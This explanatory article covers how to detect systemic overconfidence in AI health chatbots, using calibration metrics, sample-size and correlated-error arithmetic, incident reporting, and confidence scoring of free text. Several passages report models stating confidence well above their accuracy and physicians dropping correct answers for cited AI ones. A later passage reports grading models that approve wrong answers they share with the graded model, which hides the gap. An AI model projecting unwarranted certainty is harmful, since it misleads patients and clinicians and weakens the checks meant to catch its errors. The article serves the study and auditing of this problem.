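# Detecting systemic overconfidence in large volumes of AI health outputs

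## What do calibration and overconfidence mean for an AI that answers health questions?

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers at that confidence that are correct. A system is overconfident when it is right less often than its stated confidence implies. Medical statisticians have long used calibration to check clinical risk models, which turn a patient's age, test results and history into a probability of disease or death. It also applies to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which patients and clinicians now ask about symptoms, drugs and diagnoses.

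A chatbot can be wrong without being overconfident. If it gives a wrong answer at 60% confidence, it may still be well calibrated, provided that about 60 in every 100 of its answers at that confidence are right.

### The definition, and one worked example

Much of the later work on AI takes its formal definition from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write c for the stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. A system has perfect calibration if, for every value of c,

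P(answer is correct | stated confidence = c) = c

If an AI is well calibrated, 100 answers given with 80% confidence should include 80 correct ones. Calibration describes groups of answers, so a single answer, whether graded right or wrong, can't confirm or refute the 80% figure.

Suppose that a health chatbot gives 1,000 answers, states 90% confidence in each, and gets 800 right. The overconfidence gap is the mean stated confidence minus the share of correct answers:

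gap = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points

A positive gap between stated confidence and accuracy means overconfidence, and a negative gap means underconfidence. If an AI gives 1,000 answers at 90% stated confidence and the gap is ten points, a user who trusts the 90% would expect 100 wrong answers but get 200, twice as many. At 70% stated confidence, the same gap would mean 400 wrong answers where the user expected 300, a third more. Gaps at high stated confidence therefore do more damage than their size suggests, and users have the least reason to check those answers.

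### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Real systems state many different confidence levels, and a finite sample may hold only a handful of answers at exactly 0.83, too few to estimate accuracy at that level. Guo and colleagues therefore sort the answers into bins, such as all those between 0.8 and 0.9, and compute the average confidence and the accuracy within each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A perfectly calibrated system lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large dip may reflect only a dozen answers.

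Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With n answers in total and n_b of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

In the same notation the overconfidence gap is

gap = Σ_b (n_b / n) × (confidence_b − accuracy_b)

The formulas differ only in the absolute-value bars, but those bars throw away the direction of the error. In the example of the 1,000 answers this makes no difference, and both measures equal 0.10. Now take another chatbot, which uses two levels of confidence equally often:

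| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 0.60 | 500 | 350 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| All answers (mean 0.75) | 1,000 | 750 | 0.75 | 0 |

Its ECE is again 0.10, but its overconfidence gap is zero. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) also note in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that a nonzero ECE can reflect a mix of over- and underconfidence. ECE can never be smaller than the absolute size of the gap, so a low ECE rules out a large gap, but a high ECE does not establish that the system is overconfident.

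An ECE of 0.10 does not by itself show that a model is overconfident, because a purely underconfident model could have the same ECE. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on medical exam questions and wrongly state that an ECE of 0.10 translates into confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten. Their calibration curves, which fell below the diagonal for questions on social and preventive medicine, are better evidence of overconfidence.

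A model with a gap of zero can still be poorly calibrated. The chatbot in the table is overconfident in the answers it states most firmly and too cautious elsewhere, and these errors cancel out in the average. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, note that a model can overestimate in one range and underestimate in another, which a plot shows but a summary number does not. They treat the plot, drawn with confidence intervals, as the key tool, and point out that ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins.

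### Brier score, intercept and slope

Clinical statistics has three further measures that recur in work on monitoring. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the stated probability and what happened. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. In the first example, each of the 800 right answers contributes 0.01 and each of the 200 wrong ones 0.81, for a score of 0.17. If the chatbot had stated 80% throughout, the score would have been 0.16. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the best score in expectation. This makes it hard to game. But it reflects both accuracy and calibration, and a ten-point gap adds only 0.01 to the score, so the score can improve while overconfidence stays the same. If a new version of the chatbot got 85% of answers right and stated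 95%, its score would improve to about 0.14, but the gap would still be ten points.

The calibration intercept and slope come from a small regression. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The analyst fits

logit P(y = 1) = α + β × logit(c)

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the intercept α a target of 0 and the slope β a target of 1. A negative intercept means that the predicted probabilities are too high on average, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme, or too near 0 and 1. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with too low a slope for surgical patients, which may predict a risk of nearly 100% in a group where 75% have the outcome and nearly 0% in a group where 25% do. A model can have both faults. *Calibration* describes a model for coronary artery disease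 that was built on 5,677 patients at 18 centres and then tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63, so the predicted risks were both too high and too extreme.

Papers compute the intercept differently, and the choice can change its interpretation. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues hold the slope at 1 while estimating the intercept, so it measures only the average level. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* estimates the slope and intercept together. For the two-level chatbot in the table, holding the slope at 1 correctly gives an intercept of exactly 0, because the average confidence is right. The joint fit gives a slope of 0.30 and an intercept of about 0.73, which a hasty reader would mistake for general underconfidence.

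A risk model that overestimates risk is not necessarily overconfident, because a predicted risk of 2% is a very confident prediction that the patient is well. For a language model, the probability usually refers to its own answer being right, so a probability that is too high does mean the model is overconfident.

### Accuracy and discrimination are different properties

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Discrimination is the ability to assign higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is what chance would produce, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

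AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether they are too high or too low. The 2024 guidance illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, its AUROC was 0.91, yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold at which surgeons often choose the more extensive operation.

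Less extreme errors also affect patients. The 2019 paper compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that earlier researchers had tested on two million British patients. The models ranked patients by risk about equally well, with an AUC of 0.776 for NICE Framingham and 0.771 for QRISK2-2011. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

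The same thing can happen to a chatbot. If an update raises every stated confidence without changing their ranking or the answers, overconfidence can grow while accuracy and AUC, the two numbers developers quote most often, stay the same.

An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a small older network but much more overconfident. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some later families of networks were both accurate and well calibrated. Among the six language models that Boie and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy and fifth in calibration.

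### Risk models and language models

A risk model outputs a probability about a patient. Its developers fit it to records of patients whose outcomes they know, and anyone can later compare the probability with what happened. A language model also computes probabilities, but of the next word rather than of anything about the patient. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that suggests pneumonia. A clinician would act very differently on a 20% chance of pneumonia than on a 90% chance, but can't tell from the suggestion alone which it is.

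Gao and colleagues tested whether word probabilities could substitute for the missing number. They took records from 660 hospital patients and asked two open models of that period, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, whether each patient had sepsis, an arrhythmia or heart failure. They read the probability each model assigned to "yes" and separately asked for a percentage. For comparison, they trained a conventional classifier on the same records, and it did better on every diagnosis. The word probabilities reached a mean AUROC of 0.50 and the requested percentages 0.51, about the same as random guessing.

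The word probabilities are another example of how a single number can mislead. They barely varied between patients, always lying between 0.323 and 0.337. Their ECE for sepsis was still 0.07, slightly better than the trained classifier's 0.09, because they were fairly close to the base rate of 43%. For heart failure, which 11% of patients had, the same method's ECE was 0.21 for one model and 0.25 for the other.

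To check a language model's confidence, an evaluator first has to obtain it by judging the wording of the answer, asking the model for a number, or examining the model's internals. Boie and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 100. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, observe that one medical answer often contains several claims, and a model may have high confidence in the general facts but low confidence in a specific point about listeria. A single percentage for the whole answer doesn't show that difference.

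### Why a confident tone matters

Most users never see a percentage, so they judge how confident the AI is from its text. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with 301 participants and models that are now old. People who read the default explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60), while the models' internal probabilities separated them much better (0.75 to 0.78). Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

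The wording of an answer strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of responses relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and 96% on one that began "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests as few as 25 responses per phrase, so the exact ordering of similar phrases means little, but the gap between the extremes is large enough to be meaningful. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. First-person hedges lowered agreement with the system and raised participants' accuracy. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

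*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) reports a conflicting result. In this study, 115 people rated 15 chatbot replies about complaints such as chest pain and rashes, and they generally rated the chatbot as sounding confident whether its wording was meant to be firm or tentative. Kim and colleagues' randomised comparison deserves more weight, because Denecke and Gabarron showed the replies in a fixed order, did not vary tone independently of accuracy, and did not check that the two tones really differed. One reply meant to be tentative was not very tentative: it attributed a headache with visual disturbance to "probably just eye strain or dehydration", and 41 of the 115 participants judged that inaccurate advice to be accurate.

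AI answers that seem reliable can mislead trained clinicians too. General practice trainees in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, described models that sounded highly certain and revealed their limits only when challenged. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined a related problem with 46 physicians, mostly dermatology specialists, who answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer with its citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the AI's answer, compared with 2 of 25 where none did.

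## How does systemic overconfidence differ from a collection of individual errors?

Systemic overconfidence is a pattern across many answers, so it can't be identified from a single error. Suppose a chatbot states 85% confidence in each of 10,000 answers. If it is well calibrated, about 1,500 answers will still be wrong, and those errors are not evidence of overconfidence. If it is right only 80% of the time, about 2,000 will be wrong. The 500 extra errors show that the chatbot is overconfident, but nobody can tell which errors they are, because each looks just like the errors a calibrated chatbot would make.

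A single mistake is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence. A wrong answer has a probability of 0.20 if the chatbot is overconfident by five percentage points and 0.15 if it is calibrated, so seeing one multiplies the odds of overconfidence by 0.20/0.15, or about 1.33. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the chatbot was overconfident should now raise that to about 13%, and five right answers in a row would bring it back to about 10%.

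*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about diagnostic software. If a device gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease, nobody can tell from that patient alone whether it malfunctioned. But if only 30 of 100 patients given that estimate have the disease, the device looks miscalibrated.

### Bias and noise

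With c for stated confidence and y for the result (1 or 0), as in the Brier score, the confidence error of answer i is

d_i = c_i − y_i

At 85% confidence this is −0.15 for a right answer and +0.85 for a wrong one. No answer ever has an error of 0.05, the size of the actual fault. That number appears only after splitting each error into two parts:

d_i = b + e_i

Here b is the bias, which all the answers share, and e_i is noise, which differs from answer to answer and averages zero in the long run. The overconfidence gap measured on N answers is the mean of the d_i, so

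measured gap = b + (1/N) Σ_i e_i

If the noise terms are independent and have standard deviation σ, their mean has standard deviation σ/√N, known as the standard error. Collecting a hundred times as many answers makes the noise in the average ten times smaller but leaves b unchanged.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a 95% margin of 1.96 standard errors for language model test scores, and the same formula works for the gap between confidence and accuracy. With confidence fixed at 85% and accuracy at 80%, the standard deviation per answer is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. For 100 answers, the margin is 1.96 × 0.4/√100, or about 8 points. If an audit of that size measured a five-point gap, the range would be −3 to 13 points, which is compatible with no overconfidence. For 10,000 answers, the margin is 0.8 points and the range is 4.2 to 5.8.

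The table gives the chance that the 95% range excludes zero at 80% accuracy, for true gaps of five points and one point.

| Graded answers | 95% margin, in points | Chance of detecting a 5-point gap | Chance of detecting a 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 | 24% | 6% |
| 500 | 3.5 | 80% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 98% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | nearly 100% | 71% |

With about 246 graded answers, the margin of error is five points, but an audit of that size would miss a true five-point gap about half the time, because the measured gap falls below the true one that often. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap takes about 500 answers. A one-point gap takes 25 times as many, or about 12,500. These figures are for the gap across all answers pooled together, and detecting a gap of the same size for a particular group of patients takes as many answers from that group alone.

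*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using margins of this kind with fewer than a few hundred data points, because they rely on a normal approximation. The conclusion from the 100-answer example still holds, because the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, runs from about −2 to 14 points and still includes zero.

### When many people ask the same question

The square-root rule assumes that the noise in one answer has nothing to do with the noise in the next. For a chatbot this is usually false. If 100 people ask whether they can take ibuprofen with a particular blood pressure drug, one model answers all of them, and if it is wrong once it will probably be wrong many times. The decomposition needs a third term:

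d_ij = b + q_j + e_ij

The new term q_j is the part of the error that everyone who asks question j receives. The correlation r between the errors of two answers to the same question equals the share of total variance that comes from q.

With N answers that all have correlation r with one another, the variance of their mean is (σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r), because each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of answers adds a covariance of rσ². Setting this equal to the variance of a smaller number of independent answers gives the effective sample size:

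N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The effective sample size is N when r is 0 and 1 when r is 1. For values of r in between, it never exceeds 1/r, however large N becomes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula gives the exact variance of a raw average only if every error has the same variance, so it is an approximation when some answers are much noisier than others.

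When N answers fall into groups of m, one group per question, the denominator becomes 1 + (m − 1)r. If r is 0.7, 10,000 answers made up of 100 answers to each of 100 questions carry as much information as 142 independent answers. The margin is then 6.6 points, which is larger than the five-point gap, so the gap is hidden again. If the 10,000 answers instead covered 5,000 questions asked twice each, the margin would be 1.0 point.

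The value of 0.7 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet against one another on 50 questions per trial. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to 1.38 independent forecasters. With 5 to 40 copies, the effective number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.41 and 1.48, and the market was never more accurate than a single copy working alone.

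The experiment used questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and did not test predictions of future events, despite the discussion of markets and forecasters. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of questions may have inflated the correlation. They also traced much of the correlation to preference optimization, a training stage in which a model learns to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer. In one family of open models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at the smaller size and from 0.47 to 0.75 at the larger.

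Other tasks give similar values. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge ten times whether each answer matched a reference, for a total of 52,500 judgments. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, r lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly put 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models and measured how stable each answer was. Wrong answers were nearly as repeatable as right ones, with stability averaging 86.8% for wrong answers and 94.9% for right ones, where 100% means the same choice every time.

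Errors can cluster across questions that are related but not identical. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, which treats every question as independent, so each question carried about a ninth of the information it seemed to. On two other tests the ratios were 1.1 and 1.9. Health questions about the same drug or guideline could cluster in the same way, so an analyst who groups only word-for-word repeats will probably still report margins of error that are too narrow.

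Adding distinct questions is therefore more useful than collecting more answers to each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between noise from a model answering the same question differently each time and noise from the choice of questions, and repeating the questions reduces only the first. In Miller's example, where question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third, asking it four times reduces it by half, and no amount of repetition reduces it by more than two-thirds.

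Some faults affect every answer for a limited time. A chatbot that looks up guidelines might use an outdated index for a day, which would make that day's errors slightly correlated. If the correlation r is just 0.01 between every pair of 10,000 answers, the effective sample size is 99 and the margin of error is back to about eight points. Collecting more answers from the same day can't show whether the cause is a temporary fault or a lasting bias. That requires answers from other days, because overconfidence is systemic only if it persists.

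If 5,000 people received the same wrong answer, all 5,000 count toward the harm, and the log records that number with no margin of error. The correction matters for estimating how well the system will answer questions that nobody has asked it yet.

### Different companies' models make the same mistakes

Different models, not only copies of the same one, often make the same errors, so checking a model's answers with a model from another company helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option an average of 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options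 would give 13% and 33%.

Some agreement beyond what random choice would produce is expected, because exam writers design some wrong options to be tempting, and two people who had studied from different books would also choose the same ones. It is more worrying that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers and, where they knew it, shared architecture. So as models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes are shared.

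When one model grades another, mistakes they share can hide overconfidence. Kim and colleagues found that a grading model inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, because it approved wrong answers that it would have given too. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time but states 85% confidence. If the grader approves a quarter of the wrong answers, the chatbot's measured accuracy rises to 85% and the five-point gap disappears. Using a panel of graders only partly solves the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten grading models are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine grading models from seven families are equivalent to two independent ones.

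Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, studied probabilities instead of multiple-choice answers. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each gave the probability of the event in 568 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The outcomes were already known. Spiro subtracted the outcome from each probability and correlated the models' errors. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. The correlations barely changed when Spiro left out 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

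Spiro concludes that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. The formula above gives 1.2 for three models at the average correlation of 0.77, and 1.3 is the maximum for any number of models at that correlation. Both figures probably overstate the dependence. Every model's error is calculated from the same outcome, so some of the correlation is automatic. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing a misconception.

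The direction of the errors is better evidence. All three models put the probability of "yes" too high on average, by 12 points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. Averaging the three forecasts cancels some noise but leaves a bias of 11 points. (This is bias in the probability of an event. As with a clinical risk model, it is not the same as overconfidence in an answer.)

Results from forecasting may not apply to medicine. Nobody can look up the outcome of a future event, so models may resort to similar guesses, whereas many health questions have settled answers that appear many times in every good model's training data. However, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found shared errors in law, another field with settled answers. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84%, below the 91% of the best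 single model.

Errors also clustered in the radiology questions of Wind and colleagues, which are closer to the subject. Clinicians had labelled in advance which wrong options could lead to serious harm. Without reference material, more than half of the 34 models chose such an option on 15 of the 200 questions. By the published counts, those 15 questions produced about 46% of all high-risk errors. All 34 models got the worst question wrong. Wind and colleagues also formed four panels of three models each, and on average all three members gave the same wrong answer to 5.9% of the questions. The panels' majority votes were wrong on 17%, so about a third of their mistakes were unanimous, and a doctor comparing the three answers would have seen no disagreement. These were 200 written exam questions, and it is unknown how strongly errors cluster in the questions patients actually ask.

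### What case review misses, and what it catches

Hospitals and regulators mostly learn about faulty devices from reports of individual incidents. A reviewer reads each report and judges whether the device did something wrong. As the opening example shows, there may be no good way to judge this for a wrong answer given at 85% confidence. Counting the reports doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one wrong answer in 100 leads to a report. Per 10,000 answers, a calibrated chatbot would generate about 15 reports and the overconfident one about 20. But a count of 15 typically varies by about four either way by chance, and a busier month would raise the count just as a worse chatbot would.

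An update that raises only the stated confidence is even harder to catch by counting incidents, because the count may not change.

Babic and colleagues examined the US Food and Drug Administration's database of such reports for devices that use machine learning. Of the 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they linked to cleared devices, over 98% concerned fewer than five devices. Those devices weren't necessarily the worst, because the database doesn't record how often each one was used, and a conscientious manufacturer may report more. The reports could not capture miscalibration because each concerns a single patient. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after it reaches the market, likewise observes that gradual degradation is not a reportable event.

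Many events are never reported. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), followed up known cases of harm to Medicare patients in hospital. Half were missing from the hospitals' own systems, often because staff did not regard the events as harm. If staff overlook harm to their own patients, they are unlikely to report a chatbot for sounding somewhat overconfident.

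A similar problem arose in drug safety with rofecoxib, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes but stayed on the market from 1999 to 2004. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the drug, just as a user who gets one wrong answer has little reason to suspect systemic overconfidence. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) used British general practice records to compare 3,218 patients who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar patients who had not. Over the whole period, current users had an 18% higher risk than past users. This comparison would have revealed the problem after three years, and a second one, between each patient's last months before the event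 and earlier months, would have revealed it after two. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* found that the heart attack signal appeared in pooled records about four years before it appeared in doctors' reports. Both teams knew what they were looking for, so their timings are optimistic, but the advantage of pooled data over case reports is large.

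Average accuracy, by contrast, can hide a rare but serious error. One fatal piece of advice among 10,000 answers lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, far less than the 0.8-point margin of error. An auditor who grades a random 500 of those answers has a 5% chance of seeing it. Averages also weight all mistakes equally. When Wind and colleagues gave the models a correct explanation and then added one distracting sentence, mean accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.1% to 92.5%, but high-risk errors rose by about a third, from 2.6% to 3.5%.

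A single report can be enough to reveal errors like these. Babic and colleagues describe a hospital monitoring platform with only two reports, both describing a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. No patient was seriously harmed, but the two reports are enough to show that the next failure could kill someone. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes reports of at least ten injuries linked to a navigation system for sinus surgery. Most of the reports allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head. The reports don't establish that the AI was to blame, but they give investigators a specific failure to look for, which an accuracy figure would not have done.

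Reports also contain detail that a score lacks. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a study of incident reporting in hospitals, stresses that witnesses can describe the conditions that led to an event while people still remember them. For a chatbot, those conditions include the exact question. Wrong answers tend to repeat, so one reported mistake is a good reason to ask the system that question many more times and to search the log for other people who asked it.

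## How can confidence be measured across thousands of free-text answers?

Measuring the overconfidence gap requires a confidence number for every answer, but a chatbot's log usually contains only text. An auditor can ask the model for a score, read the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, or score how sure the wording sounds. These methods differ in cost and in what they measure. Patients see only the wording, while word probabilities and repeated answers mainly indicate whether an answer is likely to be right.

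### Asking for a score

The simplest method is to tell the model to end each answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100. This adds only a few words per answer if the developer builds it in from the start. An auditor who has only the log must send each conversation back to the model, which takes one extra call per answer. The model then scores a finished answer, and that score may differ from the one it would have given while answering.

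Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, tested this method on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. They asked nine models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and several open models, for an answer letter and a confidence score. The scores came in multiples of five and rarely fell below 80, whether the answer was right or wrong. The scores' AUROC ranged from 0.52 for the weakest model, close to guessing, to 0.68 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 typically stated 100 and got about 60% of the questions right.

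A score like this still yields an overconfidence gap, but the gap is not very informative. If a model always states 95%, the gap changes only when its accuracy changes.

Some newer models do better. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked models for confidence scores on short, non-medical factual questions. The AUROC was 0.81 for GPT-5-mini and 0.72 for GPT-5, but only 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. A hospital that switches suppliers therefore can't assume the new model's scores will be as informative as the old one's.

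### Reading token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each one. In the licensing-exam study, each answer was a single letter, so Bentegeac and colleagues could use that letter's probability as the confidence. For all nine models, this probability separated correct from incorrect answers better than the stated score did, with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.87. For Llama 3.1-70B, 96% of answers with a probability above 99%, the best cut-off, were correct, compared with 59% of the rest.

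These probabilities were more useful for ranking answers than for estimating how likely each was to be right. GPT-4's median probability was 100%, although it got some questions wrong. The ranking may not work in clinical practice. Gao and colleagues tested a closely related Llama model on real patient records and found that word probabilities did no better than chance.

Free text creates a further problem, because no single token carries the answer. A model may split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which makes each look doubtful although they mean the same thing. The usual way to combine n tokens with probabilities p_i is a geometric mean:

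confidence = exp[(1/n) Σ_i log(p_i)]

This stops long answers from scoring low because of their length, but it doesn't separate uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about the phrasing. Even in the exam study, where replies followed a fixed one-line template, a measure based on every token did worse than the probability of the answer letter alone (0.77 against 0.84 for Llama 3.1-70B). Bentegeac and colleagues expect confidence to be even harder to measure in models that reason at length before answering, because their uncertainty is spread over many steps.

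Token probabilities cost nothing extra when the supplier provides them, but many suppliers don't. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini for this reason.

### Checking whether repeated answers agree

If a model gives the same diagnosis five times out of five, it is more likely to be right than if it gives three different ones. Measuring this consistency requires no access to the model's internals, and synonyms count as the same answer if answers are compared by meaning.

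The best recent medical comparison is *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026). They built a system that interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis, and ran it five times on each of 551 emergency cases drawn from hospital records. A small language model converted each diagnosis into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and the consistency score measured how close the five lists were. The consistency score had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for token probability. The system got three of the 272 cases with a consistency of at least 0.90 wrong, compared with 49 of the other 279.

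On a harder set of 990 cases from published case reports, consistency was still the best measure, but its AUROC fell to 0.719. In some of the remaining errors, the system consistently settled on a familiar explanation and overlooked the decisive evidence. Wind and colleagues also saw repeatable errors in radiology.

The main drawback is the extra computation, since five runs used about five times as many tokens as one. For 10,000 logged answers, four extra runs each would mean generating 40,000 more answers. A random sample of 500 would need only 2,000 more and is enough to estimate an average, but it leaves the other 9,500 answers without a score. Using fewer runs also saves tokens but lets more errors through. At the same 0.90 threshold, seven errors passed with three runs, three with five runs and one with ten runs.

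Confidence scores also depend partly on which small model compares the diagnoses. When Zhang and colleagues swapped that model for another, the share of cases scoring at least 0.85 rose from 63% to 74%, with no gain in accuracy among those cases. A hospital that made the same swap midyear would see measured confidence jump even if the AI's answers had not changed.

Another of their experiments shows why the best detector of errors isn't necessarily the best measure of overconfidence. When they withheld the medical history from the simulated patient, it made up symptoms, and the system's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Consistency also fell sharply. Token probability and the certainty of the wording in the system's reasoning fell much less, and for pneumonia both rose to above 0.90 while accuracy dropped. An auditor who measured confidence by consistency would have seen it fall with accuracy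 and might have concluded that calibration had not worsened, even though the system's reasoning sounded nearly as sure as before.

### Turning wording into a number

The crudest way to score wording is to count hedges. The analyst lists words such as "may", "possibly" and "unclear", and a program counts how many appear per 100 words of each answer. This is fast enough to run on every answer in a log, and anyone can check the count by hand.

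Counting hedging words from a list doesn't show what each hedge refers to. "Ibuprofen may cause stomach bleeding" is a confident statement about something that happens to some patients, while "this may be appendicitis" expresses doubt about a diagnosis. The count treats both as one hedge. Standard disclaimers also distort the count, because a chatbot that ends every answer with "I may be wrong, so see a doctor" will score as cautious whatever else it writes.

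A better method is to train a small model on human ratings of whole sentences. Tao and colleagues did this in several steps:

1. Four large language models wrote answers to 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from certainty to a refusal to answer.
2. Crowdworkers rated 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100 for how confident they sounded, with five ratings per sentence.
3. The researchers discarded ratings that were more than one standard deviation from the average for the sentence's level.
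4. They set aside the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings as a test set, and trained the small model on other rated sentences.

On the test set, the small model's typical error was about 7 points on the 100-point scale, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when asked directly for a rating. The small model was also much faster and cheaper. GPT-5 took about 11 minutes and cost about 50 cents to score the answers from one benchmark, while the small model took 1.3 seconds on a local machine.

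The error is probably larger than 7 points for real readers. The third step removed about three quarters of the 50,000 ratings, including many from people who may have understood a phrase differently. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that for a sentence like "I believe the answer is apple", 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings. The sentences were also short answers to trivia questions, so nobody knows how well the model would score a four-paragraph answer about chest pain.

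Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, try to keep the disagreement between readers instead of averaging it away. They represent each statement's perceived confidence as a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean and concentration are

mean = α / (α + β), concentration = α + β

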